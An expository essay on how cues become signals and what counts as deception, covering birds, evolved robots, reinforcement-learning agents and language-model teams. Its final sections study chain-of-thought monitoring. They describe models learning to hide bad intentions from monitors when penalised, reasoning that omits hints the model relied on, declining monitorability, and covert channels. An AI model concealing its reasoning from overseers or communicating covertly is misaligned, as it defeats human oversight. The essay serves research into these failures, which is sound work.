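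Flower told National Geographic (2014) that the drongos might show how simple mechanisms can produce apparently complex behaviour. The psychologist Nathan Emery, by contrast, stressed how flexibly the birds use alarm calls to steal food, even though such calls evolved for another purpose. Both could be right, since trial-and-error learning is often flexible.

Researchers could get better evidence by letting a drongo watch while a loudspeaker repeated one type of alarm until the babblers ignored it. If the drongo then chose a different type for its first attempt, it couldn't be reacting to its own failure. But it might still have learned to avoid calls that babblers are ignoring, so the researchers would also need a version in which the drongo couldn't see how the babblers reacted to the calls.

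### Ravens and an open peephole

Ravens hide food and steal from one another's stores, so it helps them to know when another raven is watching. Scrub jays face the same problem, and move their food to a new place after another bird has seen them hide it. *After 150 years of watching* describes a disagreement about why the jays do this. The original researchers think the jays take the other bird's perspective, whereas the sceptics Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli think the jays have learned to move food if another bird was watching when they hid it.

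The sceptics' explanation is hard to test if the competitor is visible, because a bird could respond to the direction of the competitor's head without any concept of seeing. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes a test, suggested by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, that avoids this problem. Chimpanzees would wear two pairs of goggles of different colours, one transparent and one opaque, and then meet other chimpanzees wearing them. They would have to use their own experience of the goggles to work out which of the others could see.

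Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, used peepholes instead of goggles. They gave ravens food in one of two adjacent rooms, separated by a wall with two windows:

1. At first the ravens hid food either with the windows open and other ravens visible next door, or with the windows closed and the others only audible.
2. Each bird then learned to use a peephole in a window cover. It watched a person hide cheese in the next room and went in to find it.
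3. In the test, the windows were closed, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty room next door played raven sounds.

One of the ten ravens was afraid of the peepholes, so only nine took the test. They finished hiding food significantly faster with a peephole open than with everything closed, and returned less often to improve their hiding places. Both changes also occurred when the windows were open, and both make it harder for a watcher to find the food. The results with the peephole and with the open windows did not differ significantly, but with nine birds this is weak evidence that the ravens treated the two alike, and the difference in speed was close to significant (P = 0.08).

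The ravens couldn't have been reading another bird's gaze, because there was no other bird to see. They had also never hidden food near an open peephole, so they couldn't have learned from losing food there.

The ravens may have been responding to something odd about the recordings. When everything was closed, the sounds came from live ravens, and Bugnyar and colleagues didn't play the recordings with both peepholes closed. They reply that strange sounds should have made the birds cautious in general, whereas the ravens still hid food and went back to look at it. That is reasonable, but playing the recordings with both peepholes closed would have been better.

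A simpler rule could also explain the ravens' behaviour. They might guard their food whenever there is an opening between the rooms and they hear a raven on the other side. The ravens knew that they could see into the next room through a peephole, as they could through an open window, so they could apply the rule to both without any concept of what another bird sees.

Another result gives the rule some support. A bird looking through a peephole can't see the part of the next room that runs along the peephole's wall, so a raven that understood the watcher's view should have hidden food there. On average the ravens made 2.78 stores out of view and 1.78 in view, but the difference was not significant. Bugnyar and colleagues point out that the inference is difficult and that nobody knows how well adult humans would do.

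Even if the ravens understand seeing, they may not understand belief. A raven that hides its food quickly is concealing information, and it can do so without any idea that the other bird might form a false belief. The experiment is stronger evidence that animals understand other minds than the studies of capuchins and drongos are, but it concerns only part of what the traditional analysis of deception requires.

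### Deceiving people without meaning to

The traditional analysis may be too strict even for human deception. Krstić, who defended the functional account for animals, argues that it also applies to people. In his view, a person deceives if and only if the function of their behaviour is to mislead and it does mislead someone. He calls such behaviour deceptive, but deceitful only if the person also intends to mislead.

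Krstić gives the example of women in Renaissance Venice who used an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils because people found large pupils beautiful. Pupils widen when we look at someone who attracts us, and one explanation for men's preference is that large pupils suggest a woman is interested. If so, the extract worked by giving a false impression of interest. The women couldn't have known this, so on the traditional analysis they deceived nobody about their interest. Krstić compares them with the *Photuris* firefly, which flashes because flashing brings food.

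The example depends on that explanation being right. Krstić describes a more ordinary case, in which a television presenter wears make-up to look younger because he thinks his job demands it, and never considers that he is misleading viewers about his age.

A critic might call Krstić's argument circular, since these cases count as deception only if one already accepts a functional definition. Krstić replies that the cases also count as deception under Skyrms's kind of definition and Birch's. But those definitions were also designed to apply to animals without intentions, so citing them won't persuade someone who thinks human deception is different.

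Tricks invented on the spot pose a more serious problem for Krstić's definition. Krstić takes a behaviour's function to be the past effect that caused it to spread or persist. Suppose the man with the luggage has never fooled anyone this way before or heard of anyone doing so. Packing has persisted because travellers need their clothes, not because it misleads neighbours. It is then hard to see how the man deceives anyone by Krstić's definition, although he is a clear example of a deceiver.

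Krstić could answer that the man is doing something more general that has often worked in the past, such as giving others a false impression to get what he wants. But the man goes through the same motions when he packs for a real journey, and only his intention makes the fake packing an attempt to give a false impression. Artiga and Paternotte avoid the difficulty by allowing a person's intention to give an act its function. Their account then depends on the same intention as the traditional account when it explains newly invented tricks.

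## Robot experiments on leaked, hidden and false information

Biologists can rarely watch a cue turn into a signal, because the change usually takes too many generations. But a computer can simulate hundreds of generations of robots in a short time, and researchers can record what every robot does, change one condition and rerun the experiment. Most of the robots described here evolved simple controllers, some with only about 30 adjustable numbers, so any deception among them is presumably unintentional.

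### How signals begin

Signals and responses depend on each other, so one of them must first have served another purpose. In ritualization, an animal first does something for its own benefit, others gain by responding to it, and selection then favours changes to the act that strengthen the response. Scent marking probably began when animals went to the edge of their territory to urinate, which happened to show others where the edge was.

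In sensory manipulation, the receiver's reaction evolves before the signal that exploits it. Many female insects already gave priority to feeding on large prey, so a male that presented food had a chance to mate. The orange spots of guppies probably evolved in the same way.

A ritualized act often becomes exaggerated. Male fowl perform a display called tidbitting, which resembles feeding. *Exaggeration of display characteristics enhances detection* (2011) reports that some of its movements are more intense, longer and more repetitive than in real feeding, and that females searched for food more after watching videos of tidbitting than after watching videos of males feeding. A ritualized act can also lose its original trigger and gain a new one, such as courtship. *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays* calls this step emancipation.

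In their 2012 model, Scott-Phillips and colleagues found that communication may never begin, even if it would benefit both parties, because signalling gains nothing without a response and nobody can respond until there is a signal. They also found that sensory manipulation requires stricter conditions than ritualization, which fits the impression that ritualization is more common in nature. Ritualization can start from an act such as urinating, which benefits the animal whatever its neighbours do. Sensory manipulation starts from a reaction that others can exploit, which may not benefit the animal that reacts.

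Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, tested these ideas with agents that moved around a grid looking for food. Each agent had a light, and four numbers controlled its behaviour:

- b, how often it used the light;
- c, how closely its use of the light depended on being at food;
- m, how often it moved;
- d, how strongly it moved towards other lights.

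They measured the strength of the act as b × c and the strength of the reaction as m × d, and counted the agents as communicating if both were close to 1. An agent that used its light constantly but at random would have a b of 1 and a c of 0, so its act would have a strength of 0.

When all four numbers started at 0, communication didn't emerge in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations. It could emerge if the agents already lit up at food or already moved towards lights, and was more likely to if the lighting came first. Blythe and Scott-Phillips thought this was because moving can help an agent find food even if nobody uses a light, whereas lighting up is useless until others respond. When they gave agents as much income for using their lights as a similar amount of wandering would have earned, the two starting points no longer differed significantly.

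This supports their explanation, but it is unclear why the agents also hardly moved in the runs that started from 0, since wandering should have helped them too. The simulation was also a poor test of cheating, because agents could see only the lights of agents with identical numbers, so they had nothing to gain by misleading others.

People can start communicating without an existing act or reaction to build on. In comparable experiments, pairs of people invented signals because they could make it obvious that they were trying to communicate. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) presents a model in which a large population develops a communication system from individual differences in behaviour. The model requires its agents' psychological states to be aligned before they signal, which is part of what people bring to such experiments.

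### When a return to the nest became informative

In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues simulated pairs of agents living on a circle with a nest and five feeding sites. Only one site had food at a time, and only one agent, the sender, could detect it. The sender could give a signal of variable strength, but the other agent, the receiver, could perceive it only when both were in the nest. The pair's score was the share of the last 20 time steps that the receiver spent at the site with food.

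Without signals, receivers scored about 0.2, which is what they would get by always going to the same site. After 25,000 generations with signals, they scored 0.472 on average. Bernard and colleagues had expected signal strength to indicate the site, but it hardly varied. When they fixed the strength, receivers did just as well.

The receivers were instead using the signal's timing and length. A sender that found food near the nest could return sooner and stay longer. When the researchers shifted when the signal reached the receiver, performance fell in 38 of the 40 populations. When they made senders stay in the nest after entering it, so that the signal's length no longer depended on the site, performance fell in 21 of them.

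Performance first rose above 0.2 an average of only 1.4 generations after the senders' timing began to vary with the location of the food. Bernard and colleagues conclude that the timing began as a cue and became a signal through ritualization.

The comparison with urine is inexact, because the sender benefited from visiting the food only if its visits helped the receiver. The timing was therefore a cue only in the sense that a sender's network happened to produce it before selection favoured it. It clearly became a signal, because its effect on receivers was the only advantage that could have preserved it for thousands of generations.

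Codes based on timing evolved first, but codes based on signal strength worked better. When the researchers made senders travel at a fixed speed, so that timing couldn't vary, all 40 populations evolved to use signal strength and scored 0.510. But they took 42 times as many generations to score above 0.2. None of the populations that used timing switched to strength, probably because a sender or receiver that changed its behaviour alone would have disrupted the existing code.

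### Robots that gave away their food

Unlike Bernard's senders and receivers, which shared a score, the robots in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) competed with each other. The researchers simulated groups of ten in a square arena with three-metre sides, with food towards one corner and poison towards the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each time step at the food and lost a point for each step at the poison. Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

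Each robot could also produce blue light without penalty and see the blue light of others. A network with 33 adjustable weights determined how each robot moved and when it lit up. The researchers began with 1,000 robots whose weights were random. After each generation they selected the 200 with the highest scores, recombined and mutated their weights, and put the offspring into new groups at random. Because robots in the same group weren't close relatives, selection didn't favor robots that helped others in their group. They ran 500 generations and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

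In one version, every robot's blue light was on at random half the time, wherever the robot was. But robots that found the food stayed there, so their lights became concentrated there. After the second generation, blue light was always more intense near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, robots were significantly attracted to blue light. The light was a cue, because how often robots emitted it could not evolve in response to its effect on other robots.

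To measure how much this cue gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue light. They then calculated how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If these proportions are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the direction of the food is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄),

and the information in the light is

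I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4.

If the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, H is ln 4, or about 1.39, and I is 0. If the ranking always reveals which quarter has the food, I is 1. If the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, H is about 1.22 and I is about 0.12.

In another version, the use of the light could evolve. Robots again lit up about half the time at first, and information rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. But robots that lit up while feeding attracted competitors, so selection favoured those that kept their lights off, and information fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

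The robots concealed the food, but never completely. After 500 generations, some information remained and robots were still slightly attracted to blue light. On a scale from −1 (always retreating) to 1 (always approaching), their attraction averaged 0.06 from generation 36 onwards, compared with about 0.2 for robots whose lights stayed random.

### Why the hiding stopped short

Mitri and colleagues explain the remaining information by the way each change affects the next:

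1. While blue light is a good guide to food, robots approach it, and a robot that lights up at the food attracts competitors.
2. Selection therefore favours robots that stay dark while feeding.
3. As more of them stay dark, blue light becomes a poorer guide to food.
4. Robots then gain less by approaching it, and their attraction weakens.
5. A robot that still lights up at the food now attracts fewer competitors and loses less, so selection against it is weaker.
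6. Eventually, mutation produces new robots that light up at the food about as fast as selection removes them.

The measurements support this, though some only weakly. Selection against lighting up at the food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

The researchers also tested the role of mutation by cutting the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250. As expected, robots lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%. But the amount of information didn't fall significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, robots were better at finding the food, so more of them gathered there.

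Crowding matters this much because the food takes up little space. Suppose eight robots at the food each light up 12% of the time, and two elsewhere each light up half the time. Each group then has about one light on, on average. But the area away from the food is about 40 times as large, so the light at the food is far more concentrated. The robots could have removed this information only by lighting up even less at the food or by moving away from it, which would have lost them points.

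Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Blue light repelled 32.6% of them, while 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Mitri and colleagues suggest that weak selection may also help explain why signals vary so much within some animal species whose members have conflicting interests.

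### Lights in the wrong place

Robots may also have produced false information in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, used much the same arena, again with ten robots in each colony. They varied whether the members of a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the best individual robots or the best colonies were selected. For each of the four combinations, they ran 20 populations with blue lights and 20 with the lights disabled.

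The lights improved performance in three of the four combinations. Among clones selected by colony, robots in 12 populations lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. These are two different signalling systems in Lewis's sense. Populations that signalled food scored 260 on average, and those that signalled poison scored 197. No population switched systems in the last 200 generations.

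The exception was unrelated robots under individual selection. In all 20 populations, robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of them robots were still attracted to blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies with their lights disabled.

Floreano and colleagues offer a "potential explanation". At first the robots lit up at random, and others evolved to approach the light because it was concentrated around the food. Robots then evolved to light up elsewhere, which drew competitors away from the food. Attraction to the light declined during the last 200 generations, which is consistent with this explanation because robots that approach misleading lights should do worse than those that ignore them.

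The 2009 experiment suggests a simpler explanation. If robots stop lighting up at the food but still do so at random elsewhere, most of them will light up more often away from the food, even if selection never favoured the lights there. Their attraction to blue light may not be a mistake either, since the light still gave some information about the food in 2009. The simpler explanation accounts less well for the poor performance of colonies with lights, because even weak information about food should be better than none.

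It is also unclear how much a robot far from the food gains by drawing a competitor away. It benefits only if it later reaches the food and finds more room there, while robots already feeding benefit sooner. Researchers could test the deceptive explanation by making only the lights away from the food invisible to other robots. Robots should then gradually use those lights less if selection had favoured them because they misled competitors, but their use should change little if they were only left over from random behaviour.

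### A false trail made to order

Nobody programmed the Swiss robots to mislead each other. By contrast, Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, wrote a program for a robot that hides from a pursuer. They borrowed a biological definition of deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", which requires no intention. Their program works roughly as follows:

1. The robot checks whether its payoff depends heavily on what the pursuer does and whether their interests conflict. Otherwise, deception isn't worthwhile.
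2. It works out how the pursuer would have to see the situation to search in the wrong place.
3. For each false trail it could leave, it predicts how the pursuer's probabilities would change, and chooses the trail that comes closest to producing the desired mistake.
4. It lays that trail and hides somewhere else.

Wagner and Arkin tested deception with two small wheeled robots and three hiding places. Coloured markers stood along the routes, and a robot driving past usually knocked some over. The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell. The seeker also made ten trips to each place to learn what the fallen markers indicated. To fake a trip to the centre, for example, the hider drove that way until it had knocked over the red marker, then turned off to the left or right.

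The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. This is weak evidence by itself, because a seeker that chose at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time, and at least 15 times out of 20 in about 30% of such experiments. Stronger evidence comes from the 13 trials in which the hider produced the intended pattern of markers. The seeker went wrong in all of them, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 attempts. In all five of its failures, the hider knocked over the wrong marker or missed the markers completely.

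Even so, the seeker was easy to deceive, since it was programmed to follow the markers and each trial was independent of the last. A seeker that remembered earlier trials could learn to distrust this hider, much as capuchins often ignore alarm calls when there is food to compete for. Wagner and Arkin chose not to compare their program with another because an improvement might only show that the other program was weak.

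They were more interested in whether knowing about the pursuer helps the hider. In simulations, pursuers had different combinations of infrared sensors, hearing and vision. The hider could leave a false heat source, sound or set of tracks, but a sound, for example, wouldn't fool a pursuer that couldn't hear. A hider that knew nothing about the pursuer's sensors escaped 78% of the time, compared with 95% for one that knew about all three.

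The false trail is a staged cue, like the luggage that a man packs in front of his neighbours. Fallen markers are normally a by-product of a robot driving past, and the seeker responds to the staged ones as if they were by-products too.

### Signals, deception and headlines

The table applies the earlier definitions to the 2009, 2007 and 2011 experiments. For the 2007 robots, it assumes that Floreano and colleagues' tentative explanation is right.

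| Test | Random light at the food (2009) | Staying dark at the food (2009) | Light away from the food (2007) | False trail (2011) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens to the information? | It leaks | The robot conceals it | The robot supplies false information | The robot supplies false information |
| Communication: adaptive for either party (1975) | Yes | Yes, if staying dark is an action | Yes | Yes |
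| Signal: shaped to benefit the sender (1978) | No | Yes, if staying dark is an action | Yes | Yes |
| Signal: act and response each adapted to the other (2008) | No | No | No | No |
| Signal: specialised to influence by informing (2013) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deception: Searcy and Nowicki | No | No, unless darkness is something others register | Yes | Yes |
| Deception: Skyrms | No | Only if darkness counts as a misleading signal | Yes | Yes |
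| Deception: Artiga and Paternotte | No | Probably not | Yes, if the robots have states that can be false | Yes |
| Deception: traditional analysis | No | No | No | Only if the robot's calculation counts as an intention |

The 2008 definition excludes even the false trail and the misleading lights, because the victims' responses developed for real trails and for light that indicated food. It also excludes the anglerfish's lure for the same reason. The clones' lights in the 2007 experiment are signals under all four definitions, because the lighting and the response evolved together and both parties benefited.

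Some headlines about Wagner and Arkin's robot fit these verdicts better than others. The headline of Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, is accurate if deception doesn't require intention. But the release opens with a robot deceiving an enemy soldier, while in the experiment one small robot used coloured markers to mislead another.

Discover's *A Hide-and-Seek-Playing Robot Learns How to Lie* is less accurate. The robot didn't lie, because a fallen marker isn't a statement. It learned which markers fell on each route, but Wagner and Arkin supplied the procedure for using them to deceive. They wrote that how a robot might learn to act deceitfully was still an open question. Live Science's *Sneaky Robots Taught the Art of Deception* is closer, although "programmed" would be better than "taught". The 2007 robots acquired their behaviour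 without such a program, but whether they deceived anyone is less certain.

### A boundary of degree

Mitri and colleagues compare their robots with a small nocturnal rodent that an owl or other predatory bird can hear on the forest floor. The rodent can't move silently, but selection can change how it moves and which noisy surfaces it avoids. They think natural selection probably acts to some degree on all inadvertent cues, and that an animal's body and behaviour limit how much selection can change some cues more than others.

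They don't say that signals and cues differ only in degree, but their description of signals as traits "selected to regulate information transmission" suggests an argument for that view:

1. A trait is a signal to the extent that selection has shaped it to regulate what others learn.
2. Selection shapes every cue in this way to some extent.
3. So every cue is to some extent a signal.

The second premise goes well beyond the evidence. The robot experiment shows selection acting on one cue, in an arena designed so that revealing the food's location was harmful. Many animals that hear a mouse neither eat it nor help it, so what they learn from the noise doesn't affect its survival. Other cues may be almost impossible to change. For example, a mammal can't stop breathing out carbon dioxide to avoid mosquitoes.

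The first premise is also questionable, because it counts hiding as signalling. Selection for hiding works in the opposite direction to selection for signalling. A mouse's rustle is still a cue, no matter how quiet selection makes it.

Selection lowered the rate at which the competing robots of 2009 lit up near food to about 12%, because this hid information from other robots. It raised the rate at which the clones of 2007 that signalled poison lit up near it to 82%, because this provided information. Researchers could test for this difference by making the blue light invisible to other robots. Robots with random weights light up about half the time, so if the light had no effect on others, both rates should drift back towards half, with the competing robots lighting up more and the clones less.

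Whether an act is communication is still a matter of degree when selection has only just begun to favour it for its effect on others. An animal that urinates slightly closer to its boundary than it needs to is partly relieving itself and partly marking its territory. If its neighbours stopped responding, it would still urinate, but over many generations its descendants might stop going to the boundary to do it.

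## When artificial agents count as communicating

Selection shaped the robots' lights, but most artificial agents learn what to do from rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher numerical reward. *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (2020) suggests that a shared reward could sustain communication among artificial agents, as mutual benefit does among animals.

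### Positive signalling and positive listening

Researchers often give agents a channel for messages that have no effect except on the agents that receive them. If the agents then earn more, they are presumably using the channel, but the extra reward doesn't show how. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore defined two requirements for communication:

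- **Positive signalling:** an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does.
- **Positive listening:** at least one message changes what the receiver does, compared with an empty message.

Most of the measures then in use tested only for signalling. One was speaker consistency, which compares an agent's messages with its own next act:

SC = Σ p(a,m) log( p(a,m) / (p(a)p(m)) )

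The sum covers every pair of act a and message m. The ratio equals P(a|m)/P(a), so speaker consistency averages the changes in probability that Skyrms's formula measures. Suppose two acts and two messages are equally common, and the message matches the act 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, SC is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. If the message always matched the act, SC would be about 0.69.

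Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games. In each round, both agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When the payoffs changed at random, messages began to predict acts. Speaker consistency, a measure of this relationship, averaged 0.202 in games where each agent had two possible acts.

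But in 89% of test games of this size, changing the message had little or no effect on the other agent's choice, and in games with eight acts each the figure was 99.9%. Speaker consistency was still 0.198 in another version, in which the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, so that nothing an agent sent could influence the other agent.

Lowe and colleagues call the correlation between the agents' acts and messages a "byproduct of optimization". Each agent's network turned the payoffs into an internal representation, then used separate outputs to choose an act and a message from it. To act well, the network had to distinguish situations that called for different acts, so the message output tended to distinguish them too. Speaker consistency was 0.171 even when they didn't train the message output, but it fell to 0.028 when acts and messages came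 from separate networks.

The agents also had little to gain from using the messages. A classifier trained to predict the opponent's act did about as well without the message as with it, because the payoffs already provided most of the information that the message could.

Looking only at averages makes it easy to miss that an agent is using the messages it receives. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and a receiver chooses the best reply, which depends on the payoffs. Over many games with random payoffs, each announcement precedes each reply equally often, so the two are uncorrelated even though the receiver uses every message. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message while holding the game fixed, and measuring how the receiver's choice changes.

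### How researchers have used the tests since

Later papers disagree about how strongly listening indicates communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, treats it as sufficient, while *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand". Another survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), counts a receiver as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. By that definition, a capuchin that hears a false alarm and carries on eating has still listened, but behaviour alone can't distinguish such a receiver from a deaf one.

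Measures of signalling have changed less. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) still measures it by the correlation between an agent's messages and its observations. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rely partly on speaker consistency as evidence that agents on simulated wireless networks learn "genuine" communication. Their agents derive both actions and messages from one internal state, the design that misled earlier researchers. The evidence about listening therefore matters more.

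Some recent tests of communication between artificial agents use language models that work in teams. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes LatentMAS, in which one model passes the next its cache, a store of intermediate results, instead of text. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced this cache with one from a different question, with one the receiver had made for itself, or with nothing.

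On 100 school mathematics problems, giving a small model the correct cache lowered its accuracy by 1 percentage point compared with no cache. A cache from another question lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, so the correct content recovered 5.2 of them. The receiver was therefore using the content, but the harm from receiving any cache outweighed this benefit. It did about as well with a cache it had made itself, so the other model may have contributed nothing of its own. With a larger model and 60 problems, the estimates for the two effects reversed, so the pattern may not be general.

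Text messages can also be accurate but carry no information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen, so there is no positive signalling. In a more complicated version, combining such estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

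Chu and Shen also separate receiving information from using it correctly. When one message contained a complete table of 1,024 entries, the receiving model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when they let it reason for longer. So a model can pass a listening test and still use much less than the message contains.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses a similar intervention to study safety. It holds everything before a message fixed and varies whether the message arrives. Across four models, a message's effect depended on what the agent about to act needed to know.

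### Cues that pass both tests

A mouse's rustle depends on what the mouse is doing and changes what the owl does, so it passes both tests even though it is a cue.

The cache in LatentMAS can pass both tests as well. It depends on the question that the first model received, and its content changed the small model's accuracy. But *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes LatentMAS as "training-free", so nothing adjusted the first model's cache for its effect on the second. None of these papers uses the biological definitions, but under them the cache's content would be a cue. The designers pass the cache on deliberately, but that doesn't make its content a signal, just as putting a microphone under the leaves wouldn't make the mouse's rustle a signal.

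By contrast, the messages of Hu and Krishnamachari's agents change during training according to how they affect the receivers' choices and the team's reward, and the receivers learn to use them. These messages are signals by the same definitions, but only the training procedure shows this.

| Case | Positive signalling | Positive listening | Signal by the biological definitions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
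| A mouse rustles and an owl strikes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowe and colleagues' agents exchange messages | Yes | Hardly any | No, the correlation is a by-product |
| A small model receives a LatentMAS cache | Yes | Yes | No, the content is a cue |
| Hu and Krishnamachari's agents exchange messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scrambled messages of 2019 suggest a better test, which is to train an agent from the start with its messages cut off from every receiver. Any correlation that remains can't be explained by its effect on receivers, but one that appears only when the messages get through probably can. The same experiment in animals would mean deafening every owl, but it is easy to do in software.

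Testing for communication is harder when agents communicate through ordinary actions. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) uses "implicit signal" for information that other agents get from an agent's physical position, whether or not it moved there to inform them. The term therefore includes what biologists would call cues. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the receiving agents also have to tell deliberate signals from the normal effects of other agents' actions. Researchers could hide the agents' positions from one another during training, but the agents might then collide, and they would be learning a different task.

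Agents can also coordinate without interpreting signals the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), a sender and a receiver play Lewis's signalling game in separate environments with few observations in common. They can succeed even though they associate the same signal with different things. This would still be communication under the biological definitions, because reward shaped both the signals and the responses.

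### Side channels and covert channels

Computer security has a distinction similar to the one between cues and signals. The entry for *side channel* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an attacker who infers a secret from a program's running time or memory use, or from "indirect coincidental effects" such as variations in power consumption. The program wasn't built to send this information.

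In a covert channel, one part of a system sends information to another by a path not meant for communication. In what NIST calls a *covert timing channel*, the sender varies its own use of a shared resource and the receiver observes the change in response time.

A side channel corresponds closely to a cue and a covert channel to a signal, although NIST doesn't mention animals. If a program runs slowly because of the secret it is processing, the delay leaks information, but the same delay is a signal if the program slows down so that another program will notice. Measuring the delay more precisely wouldn't show which it was, because the two differ in why the delay occurs.

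### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of harmful behaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI thinks such monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

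They don't address whether the text is a cue or a signal. Under the earlier definitions, that depends on whether training rewarded the text for its effect on a reader, and at least three cases are possible.

If a program checks only whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, training favours reasoning that leads to right answers, whether or not anyone can follow it, so the reasoning text is a cue to a person who reads it.

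The model uses its own written reasoning, because it chooses each word partly on the basis of the words before it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the model's answer varied considerably between tasks. This is in effect a listening test in which the same model is both sender and receiver. The nearest biological case is sagebrush that sends volatiles to itself, and neither case is strictly signalling.

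Such text is readable largely because language models first learn to predict human writing, and people write for readers. If a model is then trained on its answers alone, the text stays readable only to the extent that readability helps the model or happens to survive the training. Davies and Bearman include drift away from ordinary language among the documented ways monitoring can fail.

A model's written reasoning becomes a signal if graders, human or model, read it and the reward depends on what they think of it. Training then favours wording that the graders approve of, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content can lead a model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. That would be concealment, as when the robots kept their lights off near food.

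In the third arrangement, graders see only the final answer but reward it for being clear or convincing. The same network writes the reasoning, so training it to write better answers can change the reasoning too, much as training agents to act well changed their messages in 2019. The reasoning might start to read like an explanation even though no grader saw it. It would still be a cue, because the change would be a by-product of rewarding the answers. Researchers could measure this influence by training one model in the usual way and another with separate networks for reasoning and answers.

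Real models often go through several kinds of training. Some models in Young's study learned from worked examples as well as from rewards. If developers had chosen the examples because people could follow them, readers would have influenced the reasoning before any reward did. A single chain of thought, like a rattlesnake's rattle, can therefore have some features that are signals and others that are cues.

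To classify a particular model's reasoning, an outsider would need to know whether graders saw it. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose, and recommend five things for developers to report:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the reasoning, along with details of the model's architecture;
- how readable the reasoning is;
- how faithfully it reflects the model's computation;
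- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses;
- how much the reasoning improves monitoring, compared with seeing only the model's actions.

At least one developer has reported each of the five items, but none reports them all. The list does not include what graders see during training. The last item is close to positive listening, with the monitor as the receiver. Reasoning that only repeated what the actions already showed would score badly on it, as would the redundant messages from 2019.

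A cue can also become less informative without anyone acting on it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in the model. It also said the model can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. If a model no longer needs the text to reach its answers, training on answers puts less pressure on it to write anything informative.

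### How often reasoning mentions a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning that produced the answer. That reasoning is hard to inspect, so researchers often introduce something that could influence the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. According to Young's summary, Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

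Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public:

1. Each model answered 498 questions without hints.
2. It answered them again with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it before.
3. If the model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced.
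4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

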